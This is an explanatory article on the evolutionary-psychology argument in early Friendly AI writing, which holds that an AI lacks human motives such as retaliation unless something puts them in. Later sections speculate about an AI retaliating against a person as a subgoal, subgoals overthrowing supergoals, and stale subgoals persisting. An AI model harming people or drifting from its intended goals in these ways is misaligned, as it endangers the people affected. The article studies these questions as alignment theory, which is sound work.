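# The evolutionary psychology argument against human-like AI motives in early Friendly AI writing

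## The two bodies of work and the ideas they share

The evolutionary psychology argument against human-like AI motives is the claim that an artificial intelligence would have none of the drives people have, cruel or kind, unless something specific put them there. People get angry when someone hits them, and love their children, because natural selection built the mechanisms for those feelings into their ancestors, and a computer program has no such ancestry. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), taking much of the biology from the American anthropologist John Tooby and the American psychologist Leda Cosmides, who studied the human mind.

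### The programme of *The Adapted Mind*

Tooby and Cosmides moved from Harvard to the University of California, Santa Barbara, where they came to direct the Center for Evolutionary Psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* dates the modern field to that period, the late 1980s and early 1990s. Tooby and Cosmides edited *The Adapted Mind* (1992) with the anthropologist Jerome Barkow, and the encyclopedia article calls the book a landmark. The name "evolutionary psychology" can cover any attempt to explain behaviour with evolutionary theory, but the AI argument draws on the narrower programme of this book.

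Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992), in the book's *Introduction*, start from the premise that there is a universal human nature. They locate it in psychological mechanisms, which are the same everywhere even though the customs they generate vary. They also hold that natural selection built these mechanisms, and most of their contributors assumed that the mechanisms fit the life of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers, which may be quite unlike life now. Our ancestors lived that way for about two million years, and the period since farming began is less than one percent of that. Because selection builds complicated structures slowly, the editors thought it unlikely that people had evolved any complex new mental equipment for farming, let alone for cities.

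They use "mechanism" to mean something that processes information. The brain takes in information from the senses, transforms it, and produces behaviour, and "the mind" is a description of that processing. They compare it to the word processor WordStar, in which the same keystrokes delete a line on any hardware. Someone who knew only how current flows through the chips would not know how to use the program. An AI theorist could easily borrow this work because it already described the mind in software terms.

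Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against the view that the mind is a general learner, which they named the Standard Social Science Model. Their primer *Evolutionary Psychology* (Cosmides and Tooby 1993) describes the model as one in which the mind begins as something close to a blank slate. It has a few all-purpose procedures, such as learning and imitation, which work the same way on every subject, and everything particular that a person thinks or wants comes from outside. They propose instead that the mind has many specialised circuits, each with some content of its own. They point out that babies less than ten minutes old turn towards face-like patterns but not towards scrambled versions of them. People also learn to fear snakes more easily than electric sockets, although sockets are the larger danger in most American communities.

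Findings like these are good evidence that learning starts with biases. They are weaker evidence about how many specialised circuits there are, or whether a motive such as jealousy has its own. The programme has been controversial from early on, and the dispute matters for AI. If people acquired jealousy from their surroundings by general learning, a machine that learned from the same surroundings might acquire it too, but if jealousy comes from a dedicated circuit, learning alone may not be enough to produce it.

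One example in the primer comes close to the later AI argument. A person who smells dung recoils, while a female dung fly approaches it and lays her eggs there. The appropriate reaction depends on the animal's circuits, not on the smell itself. Cosmides and Tooby add that a designer of brains could, in principle, connect any stimulus to any behaviour. They were writing about animals and people, but the point applies equally to a machine that someone insults or threatens to switch off.

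### Adaptation, by-product and noise

Tooby and Cosmides do not think that every trait has a purpose. They sort the features of an organism into adaptations, by-products and noise:

- An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors solve a problem affecting reproduction. Blood, as a system for carrying oxygen, is the example that Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, give in their later restatement of the programme.
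- A by-product comes along with an adaptation although selection never favoured it for itself. The primer's example is the whiteness of bone. Strong bones helped our ancestors, and the mineral that makes bone strong happens to be white.
- Noise is what chance leaves behind, such as the position of the flecks of colour in a person's eye.

They sort mental traits the same way. On their account, the ability to learn a spoken language is an adaptation and reading is a by-product of that ability, because reading takes schooling and has never existed in some cultures.

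To show that a trait is an adaptation, a researcher has to find more features suited to a particular ancestral problem than could be due to chance, and then rule out that the trait is a side effect of something else. Bat sonar easily meets this standard. Bats send out pulses faster when they chase small moving prey than when they cruise, and their sonar would be nearly useless for judging whether fruit is ripe. A trait that selection has built from many interdependent parts and many genes is called a complex adaptation (Yudkowsky's early texts say "complex functional adaptation"). Tooby and Cosmides hold that selection is the only known natural process that produces such organisation, so every complex adaptation has a particular history that explains it. They also hold that nearly every member of a species shares its complex adaptations, because of how sexual reproduction reshuffles genes.

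Biologists call the conditions under which selection shaped an adaptation its ancestral environment. This varies by adaptation and is not a single place or date. For the eye, it includes the properties of daylight, which stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years. For the mechanisms that lead human fathers to provide for their children, Cosmides and Tooby estimate that it spans only about two million years.

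An adaptation may no longer do what it once did, because conditions have changed since it evolved. A taste for sweet things led people to fruit when fruit was scarce, and now leads them to fast food. Tooby and Cosmides therefore describe organisms as adaptation-executers, which run the mechanisms that selection gave them rather than aiming at reproductive success as such. Many men will pay for sex that they hope will produce no child, yet sperm banks have to pay men to donate. If men were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, they would pay to donate sperm and would not pay for sex that they hoped would produce no child.

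Yudkowsky quotes this idea from Tooby and Cosmides's chapter in the 1992 book and illustrates it with an imaginary adding machine that evolves in a world of numbers. The machine adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, so an observer would conclude that its goal was to reach 67. But when it encounters 61, it adds 8 and gets 69. This is baffling if the machine has 67 as a goal, but makes sense if its lineage acquired one reflex at a time and does not yet have the right one for 61. Behavior that seems to serve a single purpose may come from a collection of separate habits, and Yudkowsky thought human motivation was much like this.

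### The Singularity Institute and the meaning of "Friendly"

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001. (The "Singularity" was a common name for the upheaval that would follow the arrival of minds smarter than ours.) The document is nearly as long as a book and includes answers to questions people had asked on mailing lists over the years, many of them about whether an AI would develop some human desire.

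Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The term refers to outward behaviour, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that it implies no particular internal design, "such as duplicating the human friendship instincts". An AI with no feelings of affection could therefore be Friendly. In his working model, Friendly behaviour centres on what individuals want. The AI should not cause pain or death that anyone has not chosen, and should try to fulfil people's requests. He regarded this as only a small part of the design problem.

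The standard was demanding because Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, which is an AI designed to understand and improve its own program. He expected the first successful one to improve itself very quickly to far beyond human ability, and he advised designers to plan for a rise that took weeks or hours. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where someone forecasting revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. So he ruled out any safety measure that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false, and he assumed that nobody could hold the AI back by force. Safety therefore depended on the AI's own goals. They had to be good at the start, and the AI had to want to keep them good each time it rewrote itself.

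### Supergoals and subgoals

Yudkowsky divides goals into two kinds. A supergoal is something an agent wants for itself. A subgoal is something it wants only because it expects the subgoal to serve some further goal. His example is the trip to work. A man opens the car door in order to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to do his job, which he does to make money. If he loses his keys he may take the train, and he gives up driving without regret, since he never wanted the drive for its own sake. (Money would be a subgoal too, for most people.)

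An agent can calculate a subgoal's value in such a chain from the value of the goal it serves. Suppose doing A is worth 14.81 more to an agent than not doing it, and event E has an 83 percent chance of leading to A. Then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the agent learns something that lowers the value of A to 10.06, the value of E immediately drops to 8.35. If A becomes worthless, so does E. With enough computing power, an agent could do without subgoals and judge each possible action by how well it would serve the supergoals.

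An AI may behave differently depending on whether it pursues a goal for its own sake or as a means to something else. If an AI that controls a city's traffic reduces congestion because people want to get to places on time, it has a reason not to run over pedestrians, who are also people. If reducing congestion is its only ultimate goal, it might start running over pedestrians to raise average speeds. It would do this without ill will, and without any idea that running over pedestrians is bad.

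Much of the later argument depends on this distinction. An AI might do something that people do, such as protect itself, as a subgoal, but only where that served its supergoals. Humans are harder to describe in these terms. Yudkowsky could find no single level of the human mind where the supergoals are located, since they could be placed in a person's stated philosophy, the emotions, or pleasure and pain. He attributed this confusion to evolution, which tends to add separate machinery for each useful behaviour even where general reasoning could have produced it.

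### Why AI designers needed evolutionary psychology

The designers at the Singularity Institute expected to build a mind's goal system deliberately. Yudkowsky wrote that they had no plans to build an AI by evolution, so no selection pressure would produce whatever behaviour a questioner had in mind. They still had to work out which features of the human mind any intelligent machine would have and which come only from human evolution. Programmers would have to guard against resentment if it came with intelligence, but if it came only from human evolution, an AI would lack it unless they put it in. The same reasoning applied to sympathy, so an AI would not become kind merely by becoming more intelligent.

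Intuition was a poor guide to an AI's motives. Yudkowsky called anthropomorphism, or attributing specifically human features to a mind without evidence that it has them, "the curse of futurists". He argued that people's instincts for predicting other minds evolved when humans were the only intelligent beings around. Those instincts therefore treat every mind as human, and people get no signal when they apply them to a mind they don't fit. Theories of adaptation offered a check that didn't rely on these instincts. If a motive had the marks of a complex adaptation, it needed a history of selection to produce it, so it would not appear by accident in a program written from scratch. Yudkowsky's best-known example of such a motive is the urge to hit back.

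Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn some of its goals instead of having programmers write them all by hand. He separated the content of Friendliness (which decisions are right) from the AI's ability to learn that content, and both of these from the structure that makes the AI want to learn it. He thought the last was the problem specific to Friendly AI. Given a good enough structure, he suggested, programmers might in theory supply the content just by answering the AI's questions about real and hypothetical cases, though he doubted that anyone competent would work that way. He compared this learning to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Genes hold a limited amount of information, which is enough to wire up the hippocampus, and the hippocampus then stores a lifetime of memories. An AI would likewise learn an open-ended amount using a limited architecture that somebody had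 to design. In humans, on Tooby and Cosmides's account, natural selection produced that underlying architecture.

So the argument was originally about a machine with a designed core, whose makers would know roughly what they had put into it. It was narrower than the claim that no AI will ever have human motives.

### Chronology

The main texts on both sides of the borrowing are these:

- 1990: Tooby and Cosmides, "On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual", in the *Journal of Personality*.
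- 1992: Barkow, Cosmides and Tooby (editors), *The Adapted Mind*, which contains Tooby and Cosmides's chapter "The Psychological Foundations of Culture".
- 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.
- 2004: Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.
- 2006 to 2009: Yudkowsky's essays on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, among them "The Psychological Unity of Humankind" (2008) and "Value is Fragile" (2009), and his book chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008).
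- 2011: Yudkowsky, "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI".

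## Why complex adaptations are shared by a whole species

From the 1960s, geneticists using molecular methods found far more genetic variation within species than the similar appearance of their members suggests. People differ genetically from one another in a great many ways, and some behaviour geneticists doubted that a common human nature was worth describing. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) accepted the variation but thought it was mostly in details. They argued that nearly everyone must carry the genes for any complex mechanism in the body or mind, because sexual reproduction would otherwise scatter those genes and the mechanism would not get built.

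### Parts that need one another

An organ works only if its parts fit together, and Tooby and Cosmides compare it to a car engine. A large change to the design of almost any part will stop the engine. Changing the colour of the radiator hose makes no difference, and a slightly better or worse spark plug has only a small effect. Engineers who want a very different engine therefore redesign many parts at once, so that the new parts fit each other. But mutations are random, and the chance that dozens of matching ones will occur together in one animal is close to zero. Evolution therefore mostly moves in small steps away from a design that already works.

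Human anatomy fits this pattern. Virtually everyone has two lungs, a pancreas, a tongue and ten fingers. Stomachs vary in size and shape, but they all connect to the same neighbouring organs and have the same kinds of tissue. According to Tooby and Cosmides, one would have to look at particular enzymes to find differences in design rather than in size or rate.

They saw no reason to think that selection had shaped the brain by different rules from the rest of the body. Even a fairly simple mental program has many processing steps that depend on each other, so they expected human minds to vary in roughly the way stomachs do. This reasoning from body to mind applies only to mental traits that are complex adaptations, and researchers disagree about how many there are.

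### What recombination does to a set of genes

A single gene cannot specify an organ. Tooby and Cosmides say a complex adaptation depends on hundreds or thousands of genes. For example, they say thousands of genes must act together to produce the female reproductive system, which includes the uterus, the fallopian tubes, the glands that make milk, and hormone receptors in the brain.

Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. Over many generations, this recombination separates even genes that started close together on a chromosome. Tooby and Cosmides therefore treat the genes in a population as effectively independent, so that a person who has one of the genes for an organ is no more likely than anyone else to have another.

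In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2007) turns this into a simple sum. Suppose that an adaptation needs ten genes, and that half the population has each of them. The chance that a given person has all ten is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. If 90 percent of people have each gene, about 35 percent have the full set. At 99 percent, about 90 percent do. The requirement gets stricter as the number of genes rises towards the hundreds or thousands that Tooby and Cosmides had in mind:

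| Genes needed | Each gene at 50% | Each gene at 90% | Each gene at 99% | Each gene at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | effectively nobody | 1 in 38,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | effectively nobody | effectively nobody | 1 in 23,000 | 37% |

Even a person with all ten genes, each at 50 percent frequency in the population, could not reliably pass on the full set. If she has children with someone chosen at random, each child has an even chance of getting her version of a given gene. If the child gets the father's version instead, that version has an even chance of being the right one. The child therefore has a 75 percent chance of getting each gene, but only about a 5.6 percent chance of getting all ten, so about one child in eighteen would have the complete adaptation. In a species that reproduced by cloning, all of her offspring would have it. Two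 quite different designs could then persist side by side in separate family lines, but sexual reproduction prevents this by breaking up the combinations of genes.

The low odds also mean that selection does little to promote such genes. A gene that is useful only as part of the set does nothing for most of its carriers, because they lack at least one of the others. The design can be a regular feature of the species only if nearly everyone has every gene for it.

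Yudkowsky used several versions of this calculation and stated its conclusion more strongly over time. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he imagines separate genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each at 20 percent frequency, which would give a whole eye to 1 person in 3,125. He calls complex adaptations "usually, and necessarily, universal". In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he uses six genes at 10 percent, with odds of one in a million, and drops the "usually". The arithmetic better supports the more careful wording of Tooby and Cosmides, who had written only that selection and recombination together tend to impose relative uniformity.

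These calculations assume that each person has one copy of each gene, but people have two copies of most. If one working copy is enough, ten genes at 90 percent frequency give a full set to about 90 percent of people instead of 35 percent. If both copies have to be the right ones, only 12 percent have the full set. The calculations also assume that an incomplete set is worthless, although an eye with a poor lens is much better than no eye. Finally, they assume that the genes are inherited independently. Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge that a very small number of genes that work together may stay together on a chromosome for a while, but they knew of no case in humans where a hundred had done so. (Biologists call a block of genes inherited as a unit a supergene, and supergenes are among the later challenges to the argument.) These corrections matter a lot for an adaptation that needs three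 or four genes, but much less for one that needs a thousand. Even if one working copy of each gene is enough and every gene is at 90 percent frequency, only about 1 person in 23,000 would have all thousand.

### Building the set one gene at a time

A set of genes that is nearly useless until almost everyone has it can still evolve, because the genes spread in sequence. Gene A is useful by itself and spreads through the population. Gene B, which is useful only in combination with A, can then spread too, because its carriers nearly always have A already. Other genes are part of a gene's environment, much as the weather is, and they affect whether it succeeds. Yudkowsky compares a gene like B to a fur coat, which is an advantage only where it is reliably cold.

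Suppose gene B gives people who also have gene A a 3 percent advantage, meaning that they leave 1.03 times as many children as others. If 5 percent of the population has A, only one carrier of B in twenty benefits, and B's average advantage is 0.15 percent. Once everyone has A, B's average advantage is the full 3 percent.

This difference strongly affects whether B spreads and how fast. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives two standard formulas from population genetics. A new mutation with advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. With A universal, B therefore has about a 6 percent chance of spreading and, if it succeeds, takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. If A somehow stayed at 5 percent, B's chance would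 be 0.3 percent and the process would take more than 15,000 generations. Yudkowsky estimates that a new complex adaptation, built up gene by gene, takes several million years.

A reader's comment on the 2008 essay disputed its claim that A has to become nearly universal before selection for B amounts to much. If A is at 20 percent, B has only a fifth of its full advantage, but it can still spread as long as it does no harm to people who lack A. The objection is correct, so the genes need not arrive in strict order. It matters less for the conclusion that both end up nearly universal. A is normally becoming more common independently of B, and it becomes more useful as B spreads, so both tend towards universality. The conclusion fails only if something keeps A at an intermediate frequency indefinitely.

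Later genes also tend to keep earlier ones from changing. Once B, C and D all depend on A, a new version of A may stop them working, even if it would have been an improvement by itself. Yudkowsky points out that some human genes that control embryonic growth have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies. He describes variation as a thin froth on a deep pool of genes that everyone has, and he rules out the mutants of the *X-Men* comics because a person could not be born with a complicated power that the rest of the species lacks.

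None of this applies to things people design. A programmer can plan ten new components that depend on each other and install them all at once. When a reader asked Yudkowsky whether the rule also held for ideas, he replied that it held for neither ideas nor artefacts, because people can change many parts of either together. Two AI programs could therefore differ in their whole design, unlike two members of a sexual species.

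### One set of genes, several designs

Tooby and Cosmides argue that even men and women, who differ in whole systems of organs, have almost exactly the same genes. If only women had the genes for female organs and only men had those for male organs, every child would get a random mixture and a complete set of neither. Instead, everyone has the instructions for both, and a single gene on the Y chromosome determines which the embryo follows. (Tooby and Cosmides identified it with what was then called the H-Y antigen, but geneticists have since identified it as SRY.) This gene acts only as a switch, and recombination cannot break it up because it is a single gene.

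In other species, an environmental factor determines which form an animal takes. An alligator's sex depends on the temperature at which its egg incubates. A female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on what she eats as she grows, but diet can't produce a form that her genes don't already allow. Workers and queens can look like different species, yet every gene in a worker was in a queen in some earlier generation.

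Tooby and Cosmides expected that environmental cues, rather than genetic switches, would usually produce differences in human behaviour. A genetic switch commits an individual at conception, even if the result suits its environment badly. This makes sense for sex in mammals, because the body has to start specialising before the embryo could learn anything reliable about its surroundings. A disposition to fight or to keep the peace can develop later, when the individual has better information about its environment.

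They suggest that violent treatment in childhood may be information of this kind. For most of human history, a child from a violent family would probably grow up in a violent society, so a mechanism that made such a child quicker to use force would have been an advantage. This might explain why abused children are more likely than others to be aggressive as adults. The explanation is a conjecture, and imitation or genes shared by parents and children could produce the same pattern. But if it is right, two people with identical mechanisms for aggression could have lastingly different characters.

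### Inherited but not heritable

Tooby and Cosmides thought that psychologists often confused two meanings of "genetic". In ordinary speech, a trait is genetic if people have it because of their genes. Behaviour geneticists instead measure heritability, which is how much of the variation in a trait within a population comes from genetic differences between its members.

People have two legs because of their genes. But almost everyone is born with two, so there is virtually no genetic variation to measure, and the heritability of having two legs is zero. The same holds for having an immune system or the capacity for language. Tooby and Cosmides describe such traits as inherited but not heritable, and say this is what one should expect of an adaptation. Selection requires heritable differences, but it also removes them. As the better version of a gene spreads, the alternatives disappear, and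 once everyone has the better version, the trait no longer varies for genetic reasons.

So they disagreed with critics who held that a trait must be heritable before anyone can call it an adaptation. In their view high heritability usually points the other way, towards a trait that selection has not cared much about. (Low heritability is not proof of an adaptation either, since a by-product such as the whiteness of bone can be just as universal.)

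A mechanism that everyone has can still produce heritable differences in behaviour. If all people have the same mechanism for aggression, but small genetic differences affect how much provocation triggers it, some people will be easier to provoke than others. How easily they are provoked will be heritable even though the mechanism is not, since the mechanism doesn't vary between people.

Heritable differences in behavior can arise even if everyone has the same psychological mechanism. If everyone followed the rule "be aggressive when aggression is likely to work", large, strong people would be aggressive more often because it would work for them more often. Since size and strength are partly heritable, aggressiveness would be heritable too. Tooby and Cosmides call this reactive heritability. Finding that aggressiveness is heritable therefore doesn't show whether people differ in their motives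 or only in physical traits such as size and strength.

### What is free to vary

The argument rules out one kind of genetic difference, a complex design that some people have and others lack. It leaves room for a lot of others:

- Quantitative settings can vary, such as a person's metabolic rate, general level of activity or threshold for anger. Many genes may each shift such a setting slightly, and recombining them does not break anything.
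- An adaptation that depends on one gene can be common in one population and rare in another. The ability to digest milk sugar spread among peoples who drank milk, and the sickle-cell gene spread where it protected people from malaria.
- Two variants can persist side by side if each does better when it is rare. If birds learn to look for brown moths, green moths survive more often and become more common, until the birds start looking for green ones.
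- Harmful mutations keep appearing faster than selection can remove them, and everyone carries some. Tooby and Cosmides give examples from flat feet to phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder severe enough to disrupt the whole system.
- Many differences are neutral, with no consistent effect on how many descendants a person leaves. Tooby and Cosmides think that this is the largest group.

One thought experiment starts with a population of identical brains. Each brain then receives 10,000 microscopic injuries at random places, along with a few larger ones. The people would differ in tastes, talents, reflexes and temper, but none would have a brain with a new design.

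Variants that do better when rare are the most serious problem for a strong claim of uniformity, because selection keeps them in the population. Biologists have used game theory to show that "hawks", which escalate fights, and "doves", which retreat, can coexist stably in one species. Human personality types might have a similar explanation. Tooby and Cosmides set three tests for any such proposal. The traits that make up a type have to vary together, they have to fit together as a strategy, and the strategy has to become less successful as more people adopt it. They knew of no personality trait that had passed all three.

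If one did pass, Tooby and Cosmides would expect people to share the machinery for both strategies, with a cue or perhaps a simple genetic switch selecting between them. Yudkowsky allows a genetic switch only between the sexes, arguing that with any other switch the better design would win before both could become complex. But if a design does best when it is rare, neither it nor its rival wins outright. His argument therefore does not exclude such cases, and the more permissive position of Tooby and Cosmides seems safer.

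### Why so much variation remains

If selection uses up genetic variation, it is puzzling that people have so much of it. Sex is puzzling for a related reason. A parent that has survived to reproduce has a combination of genes that works, which cloning would preserve but recombination breaks up.

Tooby and Cosmides explain both facts by disease, drawing on a theory that Tooby and several other biologists had developed in the 1980s. A bacterium or other parasite may go through nearly a million generations in the lifetime of one large animal, which gives it plenty of time to adapt to that animal's proteins. If the animal's offspring were clones, the parasite would already be adapted to them. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new combination of proteins, so the parasite has to adapt again. Because parasites adapt to common proteins, having rare ones is an advantage, and selection therefore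 keeps many versions of many genes in circulation.

This need not be disastrous, because different proteins can make organs with the same design. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses with the same layout, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. People would find the rooms in the same places in all three, but for insects the houses would be completely different. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the brick one, and ants that dig through the mortar between bricks can't digest wood. Similarly, two people's livers may do the same job in the same way and still be different habitats for a parasite.

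The brain is made of proteins too, so protein differences that protect people against disease should also cause small differences in how their minds work. On this account, most of the heritable variation in personality is a by-product of defences against disease.

Tooby and Cosmides support the parasite theory of genetic variation by citing how human variation is distributed. About 85 percent of it lies within local groups, 8 percent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7 percent between "races". This fits the theory because people catch diseases from their neighbours, so being genetically different from them should be an advantage. The figures are weak evidence, though, since migration and intermarriage would also mix genes across groups. The recombination argument does not depend on the theory, because a complex design would need all its genes whatever explains the variation.

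### Organisms as adaptation-executers

Each gene in a complex adaptation spread because it helped its carriers at the time, which is why organisms can be called adaptation-executers. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) defend that view against researchers who explained behaviour by its current effects on reproduction.

Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, among others, who wrote in 1988 that the varied social systems within a species all come from the same underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. He suspected that fewer than ten traits were truly universal. On his view, members of a species share a goal but little else. Tooby and Cosmides hold nearly the opposite view, that people share a great deal of specific machinery and that this machinery does not contain the goal of maximising offspring.

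Tooby and Cosmides argue mainly from timing. An organism gets its genes at conception, and selection had already shaped those genes under earlier conditions. Current selection will affect later generations, so it cannot explain the design of anyone alive now. If a behaviour still helps people reproduce, it does so because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism behind it. Tooby and Cosmides compare the match often seen between behaviour and reproductive success to the match between the coastlines on either side of the Atlantic. The match is real but needs an explanation, as the coastlines did before plate tectonics.

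Tooby and Cosmides think people mistake reproduction for an animal's own goal because selection looks a little like the pursuit of a goal. People easily call reproduction evolution's "purpose" and then assume the animal has the same purpose. Tooby and Cosmides accept that animals and people do pursue goals, since some parts of the mind work by representing a state of the world and acting until it comes about. A hungry man's goal is food, regardless of how food affected his ancestors' fertility.

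The adding machine in *Creating Friendly AI*, which evolved a separate reflex for each number it encountered, also illustrates how such a creature responds to change. Suppose the best total changes from 67 to 68. A machine that understood its goal could adjust all its responses at once. The evolved machine needs a separate mutation in each reflex, so for a long time it will make 68 out of some numbers and 67 out of others. Yudkowsky points out that a general ability to subtract would have needed only one change, but genes are selected for their present effects, so this later advantage could not have caused the ability to evolve.

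Tooby and Cosmides describe human emotions as complex adaptations. In their account, each emotion puts the body and mind into a state that suited a situation human ancestors met repeatedly, such as a threat or a partner's infidelity. A new situation with the same features triggers the same response, even if the response no longer helps.

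## Why an AI would not strike back by instinct

If someone punches a man in the nose, his blood races, his hands form fists and his stance changes before he has thought about any of it. He will probably punch back, and if he doesn't, people admire his self-restraint. In a part of *Creating Friendly AI* called "Reinventing Retaliation", Yudkowsky asks what would happen if someone punched an AI instead. He picked retaliation because it is easy to explain and easy to recognise as human, and he meant it to stand for any human motive that people expect an AI to have. (He thought a Friendly AI could and should go its whole life without retaliating against anyone.)

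### What a punched AI would have to work out

The AI in the example is "young", meaning it can reason but has little experience of people. When a fist hits its nose, the AI's only automatic response is to turn its attention to the blow, because the blow is unexpected and bad.

The AI may then consider that it could be punched again, and look for a way to prevent it. Yudkowsky lays out the causes of the punch as a chain. The attacker has some unknown goal that makes her want to damage the AI, so she decides to punch it. She sends her fist towards a certain place, the AI's nose is there, and the collision does the damage. Breaking any link would have prevented the damage. An AI that knows nothing about people cannot model the links inside the attacker's head, so it chooses one it understands and controls, the position of its own nose, and concludes that it should not stand in the same place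 next time.

An AI that knows a little more about people will see that moving doesn't help, because an attacker who wants to hit it will aim at wherever it has gone. So it considers her motive instead. It could block the next punch, get her to decide against throwing it, or remove whatever made her want to do damage. Yudkowsky imagines the AI asking her whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should be punching itself in the nose every so often. After a programmer explains that there is no good reason for the punch, the AI asks the attacker to change her goals so that she no longer wants to hit it.

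An AI that a human has punched would not think of hitting back by instinct. By itself, a return punch only harms a human, which the AI has no reason to want. Yudkowsky compares hitting back to responding to a fire alarm by changing your shirt. For retaliation to make sense to it, an AI starting from nothing would first have to learn several things that people never notice learning.

To strike back, an AI would have to understand that the attacker meant to harm it in particular. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with an AI that controls a city's traffic. The closest equivalent to punching this AI in the nose is removing a gigabyte of its memory. The AI knows that it needs at least 512 gigabytes to model traffic well, so it can tell that the loss will make congestion worse. But it has no obvious way to tell that the attacker was targeting "the AI" rather than the memory chips or the city's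 traffic. Humans naturally see a person as the target of an attack, but the AI may regard the distinction between itself and the rest of the world as one useful distinction among many, like that between memory and disk space.

To strike back, an AI would also need the idea of opposition. Someone who really hates an enemy will obstruct everything the enemy tries to do, just to frustrate them. An AI might learn about opposition from chess, where each player wants to prevent whatever the other wants. It would then have to see that a human and an AI can be opponents in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, since even bitter enemies usually agree that nuclear war would be bad, but it works well enough within a single quarrel. Yudkowsky thought that seeing that the two can be opponents would be the real insight, and that people overlook it because they are born with it.

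Knowing game theory would bring the AI closer to the idea of striking back. In tit for tat, a strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton made famous, a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. An AI that knew how well this works in repeated games might wonder whether to return the punch, but it would still not know what that would achieve.

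Hitting back can deter further attacks, because people are less likely to hit someone who they think will hit back. A person who doesn't respond may be punched more, including by others. But deterrence works only if potential attackers consider the consequences, and the AI would have to know that humans do. It would also have to know that a crowd that accepts a man returning a punch may want to destroy a machine that does the same. Yudkowsky therefore thought that hitting back would probably cause an AI far more trouble than it was worth. He suggested that one of the programmers could punch the attacker instead, which would deter people just as well. In case an AI understood tit for tat but not this double standard, he also wanted it to have a standing precaution against attacking humans, even when attacking one looked like a good idea.

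He didn't expect a real AI to go through all these stages. A seed AI would have read enough on the internet to know that humans hit back, and he added that a fairly stupid one might copy the response from human writing. The stages show how much reasoning a reflex spares a person. They also show that knowing about retaliation is different from wanting it, since an AI could learn everything on the list and still have no urge to hit anyone.

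### The general argument

Yudkowsky never set the argument out in numbered steps, but it has this form:

1. The human urge to retaliate is an instinct, and the instinct is a complex adaptation.
2. Complex adaptations do not appear in source code unless something causes them to.
3. Neither the programmers of a Friendly AI nor the process they use to build it will supply such a cause.
4. So the AI will not want to retaliate for its own sake. It may still retaliate as a subgoal, if it predicts that doing so will serve its supergoals.

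As evidence for the first step, Yudkowsky points out that the human response is carefully adjusted. An angry man usually throws a punch that hurts but doesn't kill, and he considers what the people around him will accept. Other instincts restrain the urge to retaliate. This adjustment looks like the result of selection on many interdependent parts, but it doesn't meet the standard Tooby and Cosmides set for identifying an adaptation, because people might also learn the right level of violence from each other.

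Yudkowsky supports the second step by saying that complex adaptations don't materialise in source code, just as pizzas don't start growing on palm trees. This is convincing for something as intricate as human anger, but less so for crude behaviour. A rule such as "hit whatever hits you" takes a line or two of code, and a programmer could write it by mistake. An AI with that rule would lack the restraint that goes with the human instinct, but that difference might not matter to the person it hit.

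Only the third step depends on how people build AI. Some people who argued with Yudkowsky said that only evolution could produce an AI, so an AI would end up with human instincts. Yudkowsky was not planning to use evolution, and he replied that even if he did, he would get a particular human instinct only by reproducing the selection pressure behind it. For retaliation, that would presumably mean a population of agents that could hurt each other, met repeatedly and remembered who had hit back. A training process that rewarded solving puzzles would not create these conditions.

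### Wanting something and finding it useful

A person with an instinct to retaliate and an AI with a subgoal of retaliating may act the same way until retaliation stops being useful. If the attacker is leaving the country forever and nobody else saw the punch, hitting her back will deter no one. A human victim may want to do it anyway, but the AI has no reason to, because its only reason for retaliating was the expected effect on later attacks.

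Yudkowsky's correspondents most often asked him what would happen if an AI's subgoals overthrew its supergoals. He replied that a subgoal in a well-designed system is only a prediction that something will serve a supergoal, so if the AI stops believing the prediction, no subgoal remains to overthrow the supergoal. He compared such an overthrow to taking the bottom block from a tower to finish the top. A builder who wants blocks only to build the tower has no reason to take one if doing so knocks the tower down.

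His correspondents often gave the example of an AI that starts investigating things to help people, and then finds curiosity more interesting than helping. Yudkowsky thought this made sense for a human but was gibberish for an AI. In a human, "interesting" may refer to automatic pulses of good feeling that strengthen a habit, but his design had no such pulses. If "interesting" just meant "desirable", the AI must have acquired a second standard of desirability, and the questioner had to explain where it came from. He accepted that an AI might explore with no particular benefit in mind, because exploration sometimes has benefits that nobody can predict. Even curiosity "for its own sake" could therefore be a subgoal.

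This reply describes how the system should work, but a program might store the value of a subgoal, fail to update it when circumstances change, and go on pursuing the subgoal after it no longer served its larger goal. Yudkowsky regarded this as a bug and expected a seed AI to find and fix it like any other. That expectation is reasonable if the AI is good at inspecting itself and the fault has not affected the part that does the inspecting, but it is weaker than a guarantee that the problem cannot arise.

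### Would an AI install the instinct to save time?

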